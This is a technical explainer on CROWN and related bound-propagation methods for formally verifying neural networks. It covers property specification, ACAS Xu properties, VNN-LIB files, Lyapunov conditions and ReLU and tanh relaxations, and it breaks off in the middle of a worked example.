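# Certified output bounds for neural networks with CROWN, and their use as verification evidence

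## Neural networks, input regions and output ranges

CROWN computes bounds that a neural network's outputs provably cannot cross while its input stays inside a stated region. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* to study whether a classifier's answer can change when every pixel of a picture may be altered slightly. Engineers now ask similar questions about networks that advise aircraft, detect malware or predict power flows. Such a bound can prove a specific property of a specific network, so its use as evidence depends on stating exactly which property that is.

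### The network as a function

A feed-forward neural network is a function that alternates two operations. Layer k takes the list of numbers a(k−1) from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W(k) and adds a list of biases b(k):

z(k) = W(k)·a(k−1) + b(k)

Each entry of z(k) is one neuron's weighted sum. An activation function σ acts on each entry separately, giving a(k) = σ(z(k)). The input x is a(0), and the last layer usually has no activation function, so the output f(x) is a list of weighted sums. Training sets W and b, which verification then treats as constants.

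Without activation functions, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum, whose range is easy to find. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped curves, are older alternatives. A classifier outputs one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score.

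The value z that enters a neuron's activation function varies as the input moves around its region. The pre-activation bounds l and u are lower and upper limits on z, so l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0, a ReLU neuron outputs z unchanged throughout the region, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases the ReLU is linear over the region. A neuron with l < 0 < u is called unstable, and ReLU networks are difficult to verify only because of unstable neurons.

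### Regions, properties and verdicts

An input region is the set of inputs that a claim covers. It is usually a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each coordinate, or a ball, which contains all points within a distance ε of one chosen input. If distance is measured as the largest change in any single coordinate, the ball is also a box. For an image, this means each pixel value can rise or fall by up to ε. A typical choice for small colour images is ε = 1/255, which is one step of an 8-bit colour value.

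A property, or specification, is a statement that every input in the region gives outputs that satisfy certain inequalities. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P describes the region and Q the acceptable outputs. Their standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take five measurements, such as the distance and speed of an intruding aircraft, and choose one of five advisories. One property its engineers wrote is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In a verifier's input file, P becomes five intervals and Q becomes a constraint on the five advisory scores.

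A certified lower bound is a number that a network output is proved never to fall below for any input in the region, and a certified upper bound is one it is proved never to exceed. If a property requires an output to stay positive, a certified lower bound of 0.2 proves the property, but a bound of −0.2 leaves it undecided. The output might fall to −0.2, or its true minimum might be 0.3 and the bound loose.

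A verifier needs three possible verdicts: the property holds, it is violated, or the answer is unknown. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property file describes a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the requirement. "Unsat" therefore means that no such input exists, so the property holds, and "sat" means that the verifier found one. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

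A method is sound if it never reports a property as proved when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. CROWN on its own is sound, at least in exact arithmetic, but incomplete, and the 2026 contest gives some idea of how much the incompleteness matters. One deliberately basic entrant, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and a version of CROWN with optimised settings, and then stops. On the 3,373 problems of the main track, it reported 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also uses branch and bound, which divides an undecided problem into cases. It reported 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the gap, but nearly all of the gap is in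 the number of proofs.

### Why testing cannot settle the question

A test evaluates the network at one point, but an input region normally contains infinitely many, so a network can pass a million tests and still fail at another point in the region. If pixels are limited to whole-number values, the number of points is finite but still too large to test exhaustively. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Allowing just two values for each pixel gives 2^784 images.

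Testers can search more effectively than by trying random points. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most favours a wrong answer while keeping it inside the region. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a case where this attack fails. They attacked a small image classifier on a handwritten eight, with ε = 0.1, taking 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points. The network still classified the worst image they found as an eight, but an exhaustive search found another image in the same region that the network classified as a two.

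The same weakness affects any output range estimated from samples. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, spreads test points evenly over the region, refines the most promising ones and reports the range of outputs found. That range lies inside the true range, whereas a certified range must enclose it, so SobolBox's developer describes the tool's "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound. Testing can still disprove a property, because a single violating input is enough and anyone can confirm it by running the network. Several verifiers therefore begin with an attack, which searches for such an input.

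### Why exact answers are expensive

ReLU networks can be verified exactly. Fixing each unstable neuron as either on (passing its value through) or off (outputting zero) makes the network linear, and a linear program can then efficiently determine whether a violating input exists for that pattern. But n unstable neurons have 2^n on-off patterns, so checking them all becomes impractical as n grows. The ACAS Xu prototypes, which are tiny by current standards, have 300 ReLU neurons each.

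Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that some such blow-up is probably unavoidable, because the problem is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in the worst case, and such an algorithm would solve every other problem in the class NP as well. Their proof translates a classic NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3, a single ReLU computes

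1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Add up the results for m clauses, and the total reaches m exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. A fast, general way of deciding whether a network output can reach a given value would therefore solve 3-SAT.

The published proof had gaps. Because network inputs are real numbers, the construction has to exclude values strictly between 0 and 1. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found that the part meant to do this accepts intermediate values such as 0.5. Their replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that a solution can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the solution without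 showing that its digits could be written in reasonable space, so Sälzer and Lange used the on-off pattern of the ReLU neurons instead. The theorem still holds, and they proved that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

Finding an approximate answer can also be hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest change to an input that alters a network's answer, measured as the total change across all coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of this minimum within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

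These are worst-case results, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks because their search could usually ignore most of the ReLU neurons, though a single query could still take hours. A bounding method is not guaranteed to settle every question, but it quickly computes a range that is certain to contain the true output range.

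### Interval bound propagation

The simplest bounding method, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron from layer to layer. In a weighted sum, a positive weight takes the low end of its input's interval for the lower bound and the high end for the upper bound. A negative weight takes them the other way round. The documentation of TorchLean, a library for neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, gives a small example in TorchLean's *Verification*. Let x1 lie in [0, 1] and x2 in [−1, 2], and let

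y = 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 0.5

The two bounds are

- lower: 3·0 − 2·2 + 0.5 = −3.5
- upper: 3·1 − 2·(−1) + 0.5 = 5.5

so y lies in [−3.5, 5.5]. Gowal and colleagues do the same calculation with midpoints and half-widths, which suits computers better. The midpoint of the output is W times the input midpoints plus b, and its half-width is W with all minus signs removed, times the input half-widths. Here that gives a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 4.5, which is the same interval.

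ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of the interval for y shows that max(0, y) lies in [0, 5.5]. Repeating these two steps up to the last layer produces certified bounds on the outputs and takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bounds are sound because if every value entering a layer lies in its interval, so does every value leaving it.

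The interval is exact for this one sum, since the output is −3.5 at x1 = 0, x2 = 2, and 5.5 at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. Precision can be lost when a later layer combines several intervals, because an interval does not record which inputs made a value large. Suppose a second neuron copies x2, and the next layer computes y + 2·x2. IBP adds the extremes and gets [−5.5, 9.5], but reaching 9.5 would require x2 to be −1 and 2 at the same time. The x2 terms actually cancel, leaving 3·x1 + 0.5, whose true range is [0.5, 3.5]. The output is therefore always positive, but IBP cannot prove it.

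With interval bound propagation (IBP), each layer of a deep network inherits the excess width of the previous layer's intervals. The final intervals are often too wide to prove anything, although training a network with IBP in mind can keep them narrow. CROWN avoids much of this widening by carrying linear expressions back to the input instead of just numeric bounds, so that terms can still cancel. To do this, it must enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines.

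### Where CROWN came from

CROWN builds on Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018. Fast-Lin encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. On small networks, its certified distances were within a factor of two to three of Reluplex's exact ones, and it took less than a ten-thousandth of the time. Later that year, an overlapping group of researchers introduced CROWN, which lets the two lines have different slopes and also handles sigmoid, tanh and other activation functions. Zhang and colleagues reported certified distances up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. In 2019, Singh and colleagues developed a very similar method, DeepPoly, from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis by safe over-approximation. The explainer *Bound Propagation Approaches in Neural Network Verification* calls DeepPoly and CROWN "basically the same", apart from a detail of how each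 uses intermediate bounds on the way back to the input. The leading verifiers are now based on CROWN. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won the VNN-COMP verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in 2026, narrowly ahead of Vibecheck, a new verifier that also optimises CROWN-type lines. MATLAB users have been able to call α,β-CROWN since release R2026a, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates this on the aircraft networks.

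### The order of work

To use such a bound as evidence, the user first states the property as an inequality on the network's output, then computes a bound and tightens it if it is inconclusive. The user then checks the result, ideally with a certificate, which is a file that lets a separate program re-check the verdict. After that, the user judges what the proved inequality establishes about the system in service, and records the network, the region, the tool and its settings so that someone else can repeat the work. Stating the property has to come first and deserves the most care, because a correct proof of the wrong inequality will pass every later mechanical check.

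## Stating the property as an inequality on the network's output

A CROWN verifier answers one kind of question. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it as

F(x) > 0 for every x in B

where B is a box and F returns a single number. F can be any function built from steps that the verifier has bounding rules for, such as sums, products, ReLU, tanh and sine. Usually it is the network followed by a little arithmetic on its outputs. Putting a requirement into this form takes two decisions: which box of inputs it covers, and which quantity is positive exactly when the network meets it. A rule that an output must stay below 5, for instance, becomes F(x) = 5 − f(x).

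### One margin for each rival class

Suppose a classifier assigns class c to an image and must keep doing so for every image in the box. For each rival class j, the margin is

m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

The prediction stays at c as long as every margin is positive, even if the individual scores change. For a ten-class network, this means proving nine inequalities.

Bounding f_c from below and f_j from above, then subtracting, is sound but loses cancellations in the same way as IBP. An example from TorchLean's documentation has an input x in [0, 1] and two scores, x and x − 0.1. The first score lies in [0, 1] and the second in [−0.1, 0.9], so the separate intervals give a lower bound of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 on the margin, which is too low to prove the property. Subtracting before bounding gives a margin of x − (x − 0.1) = 0.1 for every x, which proves it.

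Bounding each score separately is sometimes enough to show that one exceeds the other. For x in [0.9, 1.1] and scores 2x and x + 0.4, the separate bounds give a margin of at least 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. Bounding the difference, x − 0.4, directly gives a tighter lower bound of 0.5.

The subtraction adds almost no computation. The last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the same hidden neurons, so a margin is also a weighted sum of those neurons, with weights w_c − w_j and bias b_c − b_j. The verifier can replace the last layer with one that outputs the margins, and CROWN then works backward from the margins.

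Requiring a network's predicted quantity y to lie between low and high takes two inequalities, y − low > 0 and high − y > 0. One set of problems in the VNN-COMP competition uses networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of its properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges.

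### A property of the aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu prototype consists of 45 networks. Its designers split the job by the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and by the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, for which they chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading, in radians
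- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the option with the lowest score, so the inequalities are the reverse of those for an ordinary classifier, which chooses the highest.

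Verification researchers have used the same ten properties of these networks since 2017. Property 3 is the earlier example of an intruder directly ahead and approaching. Its input region is

- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ 3.141592
- 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200
- 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

The original statement gives only lower limits for ψ and the two speeds. A box also needs upper limits, so the ones here are the largest values that the other properties use. In this box, "directly ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees of the nose and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, so the property does not cover an intruder at 2,000 feet.

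The output requirement is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Let y0 be its score and y1 to y4 the scores of the four turns. At least one turn must score lower than y0, so

F(x) = max(y0 − y1, y0 − y2, y0 − y3, y0 − y4) > 0

Property 5 has the opposite structure. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise "strong right", so the score for "strong right" must be lower than the other four. F is then the minimum of the four differences. Property 1 limits a single score. When the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500.

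A property also has to specify which networks it applies to. The original specification of property 3 covers 42 networks and excludes three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition instead checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems, each with a 116-second limit.

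The ranges above are in feet and radians, but engineers often rescale inputs before training. If the network file expects rescaled values, the property must use them too. This conversion is easy to get wrong, and a mistake makes the verifier check the wrong box without reporting an error.

### Combining conditions with "and" and "or"

If several inequalities must all hold, the verifier can prove them one at a time. The proof is harder when only one of them must hold at each input. For example, at least one of x + 0.1 > 0 and 0.1 − x > 0 holds for every x in [−1, 1], but each expression falls to −0.9 at one end of the interval, so neither inequality holds throughout. Splitting the interval at zero solves this, because the first expression is at least 0.1 on the right half and the second is at least 0.1 on the left half. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN does this in general, by bounding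 all the alternatives together and finishing with a sub-box as soon as any one of them has a positive lower bound there.

"If A then B" is also an "or" condition, since it is equivalent to "not A, or B". To require g(x) ≤ 0 wherever the length ‖x‖ is at most 1, the user runs the verifier to prove that every x satisfies ‖x‖ − 1 > 0 or −g(x) ≥ 0.

Any mixture of "and" and "or" conditions can be rewritten as a list of "or" conditions that must all hold. For example, property 8 of ACAS Xu requires the network to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left", so one of those two scores must be the lowest. For each of the other three advisories, the verifier must then prove that "clear of conflict" or "weak left" scores lower than it.

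Similar rewriting helps with input regions that are not boxes. Property 6 covers intruders on either side but not ahead, so θ lies in one of two separate intervals, and the user proves the property on a box for each. For a curved region, the user takes a box that surrounds it and proves "x is outside the region, or the requirement holds". The user can also put another network in front of the classifier. In one competition benchmark, a generative network takes an image and a few numbers that control how far to shear it, then passes the distorted image to a digit classifier. The box covers the control numbers, and no box of pixel values would describe the resulting set of images well.

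### A controller that must bring a system to rest

Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with controllers. A controller π reads the state x of a machine, such as its position and speed, and outputs an action. A model D of the machine's dynamics then gives the state one time step later. Together they move the system from x to

g(x) = D(x, π(x))

Engineers want to show that the system settles at a chosen resting state, called the equilibrium. This is a claim about infinitely many steps, and a verifier can only bound a formula with finitely many. A Lyapunov function reduces the claim to a single step. It is a function V that behaves like energy: it is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If each step lowers V by at least a fixed fraction κ, V shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the equilibrium. The condition to prove is

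F(x) = (1 − κ)·V(x) − V(g(x)) ≥ 0

V is often a neural network itself. To bound F, the user joins the controller, the dynamics and both uses of V into one computation graph, a chart of elementary operations that each take the results of earlier ones. The verifier treats this graph as it would a single network.

A one-dimensional case shows why the parts belong in one graph. Let the action be added to the state, let the controller output −0.5x, and let V(x) = x². Then g(x) = 0.5x and V(g(x)) = 0.25x². With κ = 0.1,

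F(x) = 0.9x² − 0.25x² = 0.65x²

For x between 0.1 and 1, F is at least 0.0065, so V falls by the required fraction at every step. Bounding V(x) and V(g(x)) separately gives a lower bound of only 0.9·0.01 − 0.25 = −0.241, which is too weak to prove this. As with the two class scores, the separate bounds are looser together because they combine values from different inputs.

F is exactly zero at x = 0, as in every such problem, because the equilibrium maps to itself and V is zero there. No verifier can therefore prove F > 0 on a box that contains the equilibrium, and close to it F is so small that even a slightly loose bound will fail. One remedy is to allow a tolerance. Example code by Li and colleagues requires V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)·V(x) to stay below 0.000001. With κ = 0.1, this guarantees a decrease in V only where V(x) is at least 0.00001. The other remedy is to exclude a small neighbourhood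 of the equilibrium, where V(x) < c1, and prove the decrease everywhere else. The proof then shows that the system reaches the neighbourhood, but its behaviour inside needs a separate argument.

Then there is the shape of the region. Lyapunov theory works with sets of the form V(x) < ρ, which are usually curved, whereas the verifier needs a box. Demanding a decrease over the whole box often fails even when V is a valid Lyapunov function on a smaller set. Li and colleagues therefore use an "or" condition for every x in the box B:

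(F(x) ≥ 0 and g(x) is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ

Let S be the part of B where V(x) < ρ. From any state x in S, the next state is in B, and V there is at most (1 − κ)·V(x), which is below ρ. The next state is therefore also in S, so the system never leaves S. A set with this property is called forward invariant. Since V also keeps falling, every path that starts in S leads to the equilibrium.

Excluding the neighbourhood adds "or V(x) < c1" to the decrease condition. In a system that moves in steps, the user must then prove that a step from inside the neighbourhood cannot leave S, because the weakened condition no longer rules this out. For systems that move continuously, Li and colleagues require the rate of change of V to be sufficiently negative wherever V lies between c1 and a larger value c2, and the motion at the walls of the box to point inward wherever V is at most c2. Every path that starts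 with V at most c2 then enters the inner set in finite time and stays there. The rate of change depends on the gradient of V, so α,β-CROWN adds the steps of the gradient calculation to the graph and bounds them like any others.

All of this applies to the model D. One competition benchmark, for a two-dimensional quadrotor, replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the proved inequality applies to the approximation.

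### Sets that a system never leaves

Some safety requirements do not need the system to settle anywhere, only to stay within a set that contains no dangerous states. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, treat the whole controlled system as one function from the current state to the next and ask whether every state in a box leads to a state in the same box. With n state variables, this is 2n inequalities:

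g_i(x) − low_i ≥ 0 and high_i − g_i(x) ≥ 0

If they all hold, the box is forward invariant, at least at the moments when the controller acts.

A strongly nonlinear system, however, is unlikely to have a box-shaped invariant set. Song and colleagues therefore train an invertible network to map the states into new coordinates. They pick a box in those coordinates, train the network until the box appears to be invariant, and then use α,β-CROWN to check whether it is. They found an invariant set for each of their 45 test systems without altering the controller, so the method suits a regulator who has to judge a finished product.

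The safe set can also be described by a barrier function h, which is at least zero on safe states and negative elsewhere. The rate of change of h must be at least −α·h(x) for some positive constant α. This lets h decrease quickly far inside the safe set, but on the boundary, where h is zero, it cannot decrease at all. As with the Lyapunov condition, the verifier works over a box surrounding the safe set, and proves that every x in the box either satisfies this inequality or has h(x) < 0.

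### Comparing two copies of a network

Some requirements compare a network's outputs on two inputs. For example, a database may use a network to estimate how many rows a query will return, and a broader query should never get a lower estimate. This property, called monotonicity, relates two evaluations of the network, so the user combines two copies, with inputs x and x′, into one larger network whose output is f(x′) − f(x).

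The pairs with x′ ≥ x do not form a box, but writing x′ = x + δ fixes that. Now x ranges over one interval and δ over another, such as [0, 0.2], and the condition is

F(x, δ) = f(x + δ) − f(x) ≥ 0

Li and colleagues use the same substitution to prove that neighbouring paths of a controlled system get closer to each other. At δ = 0 the two copies agree and F is zero, so a strict inequality fails, as it did at the equilibrium. The user has to allow a tolerance or start δ slightly above zero.

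The inequalities can also compare the outputs of two networks. Engineers often shrink a trained network f by storing its weights with less precision, which is called quantisation, and want to know that the new version h gives nearly the same outputs. Both networks receive the same input, and each output must satisfy τ − (f − h) ≥ 0 and τ + (f − h) ≥ 0, where τ is the largest acceptable difference.

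The most ambitious two-copy property is global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within a distance δ of each other, anywhere in the input space, give outputs that differ by at most a set amount. Ordinary robustness covers only inputs near one chosen input. Global robustness is much harder to prove because the verification problem has twice as many ReLU neurons and covers a far larger region.

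### Claims that do not fit

"F(x) > 0 for every x in the box" describes the worst case. It cannot express "the classifier is right 99% of the time", because a box does not specify how often each input occurs. A worst-case bound also limits the average (an error that never exceeds 5 cannot average more than 5), but this limit is usually weak.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) treats claims about probabilities as a separate problem. One example is demographic parity, which might require a loan-approval network's approval rate for disadvantaged applicants to be at least 0.8 times the rate for advantaged ones. To state this, the user must supply a probability distribution over applicants. The method still relies on ordinary output bounds. It divides the input space into boxes, bounds the network's output on each, and uses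 those bounds to calculate lower and upper limits on each probability. It then refines the division until the limits prove or disprove the claim. On a set of probabilistic robustness questions about ACAS Xu, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

Other requirements have no formula, so the user can only verify a substitute. One competition benchmark is meant to help chatbots recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers wrote variations of each such question, converted them into lists of 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contained them. The property requires the classifier to accept every point in that box. Proving it does not show that the box contains every way of asking the question, or that each point in it corresponds to a sentence.

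### The property file

Verifiers usually read two files. The network is in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format that stores the graph of operations and the trained weights. The property is in VNN-LIB, a small language that borrows its notation from general-purpose logic solvers. A version 1.0 file for the two-score example looks like this:

```
; one input, two class scores; class 0 should win
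(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

; the input region
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))

; the counterexample: class 1 scores at least as high
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

X stands for inputs and Y for outputs, numbered from zero. Because the file describes a counterexample, its last line states the opposite of the property the user wants to prove. The margin here is always 0.1, so no input satisfies every line and the answer is "unsat".

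Forgetting to negate the property can produce a convincing false result. Suppose the last line were (> Y_0 Y_1), which is the desired behaviour, and the network always scored class 1 higher. No input would satisfy the file, so the verifier would correctly return "unsat", and the user would record a proof of robustness for a network that is wrong on every input.

Negation also swaps "and" with "or". With three classes, class 0 must beat both rivals, so a counterexample is an input where either rival catches up:

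```
(assert (or (<= Y_0 Y_1) (<= Y_0 Y_2)))
```

Writing the two comparisons as separate assert lines would be a mistake, because separate lines must all hold at once. The verifier would then search for an input where both other classes score at least as high as class 0, and "unsat" would prove only that class 0 never has the lowest score. Property 3 of ACAS Xu does need separate lines, because its counterexample is an input where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, so y0 must be at most each of y1, y2, y3 and y4.

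### What changed in VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was widely used but had no official grammar. Each team wrote its own program to read the files, and these programs accepted slightly different dialects. Cordeiro and colleagues complained in 2025 that the language also lacked a formal semantics, meaning a precise definition of the mathematical problem a file describes. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add that a file could describe only one network with one input and one output, and could not state which kind of numbers to use. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks run in rounded floating-point arithmetic, so two tools could interpret the same file as different problems.

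Users worked around the limits of VNN-LIB by moving parts of the property into the network. One benchmark checks whether a network's predictions for a power grid respect physical constraints. VNN-LIB could not express the sines and cosines in these constraints, so the designers added layers that compute the size of each violation. In another benchmark, the acceptable output depends on the input, so the designers added a connection that copies the input to the output. For properties that involve two copies of a network, users merged the copies into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is no longer the one deployed, and that merging prevents a verifier from reusing bounds between identical copies.

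Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, along with ready-made parsers for several programming languages and a standard way to call a verifier from the command line. A version 2.0 file begins with its version number, declares one or more networks and then lists the assertions. After the version line, a monotonicity query reads:

```
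(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input X2 real [1])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X2[0] 0.0) (<= X2[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] X2[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] Y2[0]))
```

The counterexample is a pair of inputs where the second is at least as large as the first but gets a smaller output. The line "equal-to f" declares that both copies use the same model file. "isomorphic-to" is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after quantisation. Files can also constrain values inside the network.

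The word "real" explicitly allows the verifier to reason in exact arithmetic, but the result may not hold for the rounded computation. A user who wants a claim about the rounded computation writes a type such as float32 instead. The new grammar includes addition, subtraction and multiplication but not sine, so the power-grid benchmark would still need its extra layers.

Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 file, and that some in the secondary track had only that version. Tools that did not support a construct in version 2.0 fell back on version 1.0 where they could. The organisers hope to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

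VNN-LIB 2.0 keeps the property and the network in separate files, and the property file does not identify a particular network. The user pairs the two files when calling the verifier, which matches the declared inputs and outputs to those in the ONNX file by order. An engineer can therefore re-export a network with new internal names without changing the property file. But if a re-export swapped two outputs of the same shape, the same file would express a different property, without any warning. ONNX still has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to whatever meaning a given ONNX version assigns to the network, so the exact content of a property depends on that version as well as on the two files.

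## Computing an output bound with CROWN

CROWN proves F(x) > 0 by finding a linear function that never rises above F in the input region. The minimum of a linear function over a box or ball has a simple formula, and if that minimum is positive, F is positive throughout the region. The network's weighted sums are linear, so only the activation functions need to be approximated. CROWN encloses each one between two straight lines, then works backward from the output, replacing activation functions with lines until the expression contains only the input.

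### Two lines around a ReLU

Only an unstable ReLU neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs two different lines. If z is the value entering the neuron, they are

- upper: u·(z − l)/(u − l)
- lower: a·z, for some a between 0 and 1

The upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this chord between l and u, and any lower line would pass below one of the two end points. The lower line passes through the origin with slope a, and it stays at or below ReLU because a·z ≤ z when z is positive and a·z ≤ 0 when z is negative.

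Every a from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. A larger a fits the ReLU better where z is positive and worse where z is negative. Zhang and colleagues choose the a that minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. That area is a·l²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − a)·u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in a, so it is smallest at a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and at a = 0 otherwise. Fast-Lin uses a = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one.

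Minimising the area is only a rule of thumb. Suppose the output is a single ReLU with z in [−1, 3]. The rule sets a = 1, which gives a lower bound of −1 on the output, although simple intervals give the exact minimum, 0. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) note in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that setting a = 0 guarantees a tighter relaxation than the interval one. A tool can also compute the interval bounds and keep them as a fallback, as TorchLean does. The best line depends on how later layers use the neuron's output, and *Fastened CROWN* (2019) reports that lines closer to the activation function can sometimes produce looser output bounds. Later versions of CROWN therefore optimise a for the property being verified.

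### Lines for tanh and sigmoid

Tanh and sigmoid are convex for negative z and concave for positive z. A chord lies above a convex curve and a tangent lies below it, and for a concave curve it is the other way round. This gives the following rules, which also work for arctan:

| Range of z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | chord between the end points | tangent at any point from l to u |
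| u ≤ 0 | tangent at any point from l to u | chord between the end points |
| l < 0 < u | line through the right end point that touches the curve at some d ≤ 0 | line through the left end point that touches the curve at some d ≥ 0 |

When the range includes zero, a chord can cross the curve, so CROWN looks for a line that starts at one end point and just touches the curve on the other side of zero. For the upper line, the point of contact d satisfies

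(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d)

where σ′ is the slope of the curve. This equation has no simple solution for tanh or sigmoid, so CROWN finds d by binary search. If d lies beyond u, the chord is a valid upper line after all. The lower line works in the same way from the other end.

For tanh on [−1, 1], the upper line starts at (−1, −0.76), has a slope of about 0.82 and touches the curve near z = 0.46. It reaches 0.87 at z = 1, where tanh is 0.76. The lower line is the upper line reflected through the origin.

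Other methods use different lines. DeepZ has a rule for these functions that needs no search for a tangent, and DeepPoly, a later method from the same group, adopted it. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), CROWN's lines are more precise when the range includes zero. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that CROWN and DeepPoly give numerically identical bounds for ReLU networks.

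A tangent can also be placed at different points. Placing it at the midpoint of the range minimises the area between the tangent and the curve, but another method picks the tangent parallel to the opposite line. As with ReLU, a closer fit does not guarantee a better result. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example in which apparently tighter lines produce an output range of [−0.079, 6.073], which just fails to settle the property.

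### Substituting backward

Suppose the goal is a lower bound on F. The last layer makes F a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer, plus a constant. CROWN then repeats three steps:

1. For each neuron in the current layer, check the sign of its coefficient. If the coefficient is positive, replace the activation function with its lower line. If it is negative, use the upper line.
2. Replace each z with the weighted sum that defines it, which is a linear expression in the outputs of the layer before.
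3. Add up the coefficients of each of those outputs, and move back one layer.

The sign of the coefficient matters because a term such as −3·σ(z) is smallest when σ(z) is largest. For an upper bound on F, CROWN uses the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative.

The cancellation that interval bound propagation misses happens in step 3, when several neurons depend on the same earlier value.

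### A two-neuron example

Let x1 and x2 each lie in [−0.5, 1.5], and let

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 + x2 − 1
- g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + b

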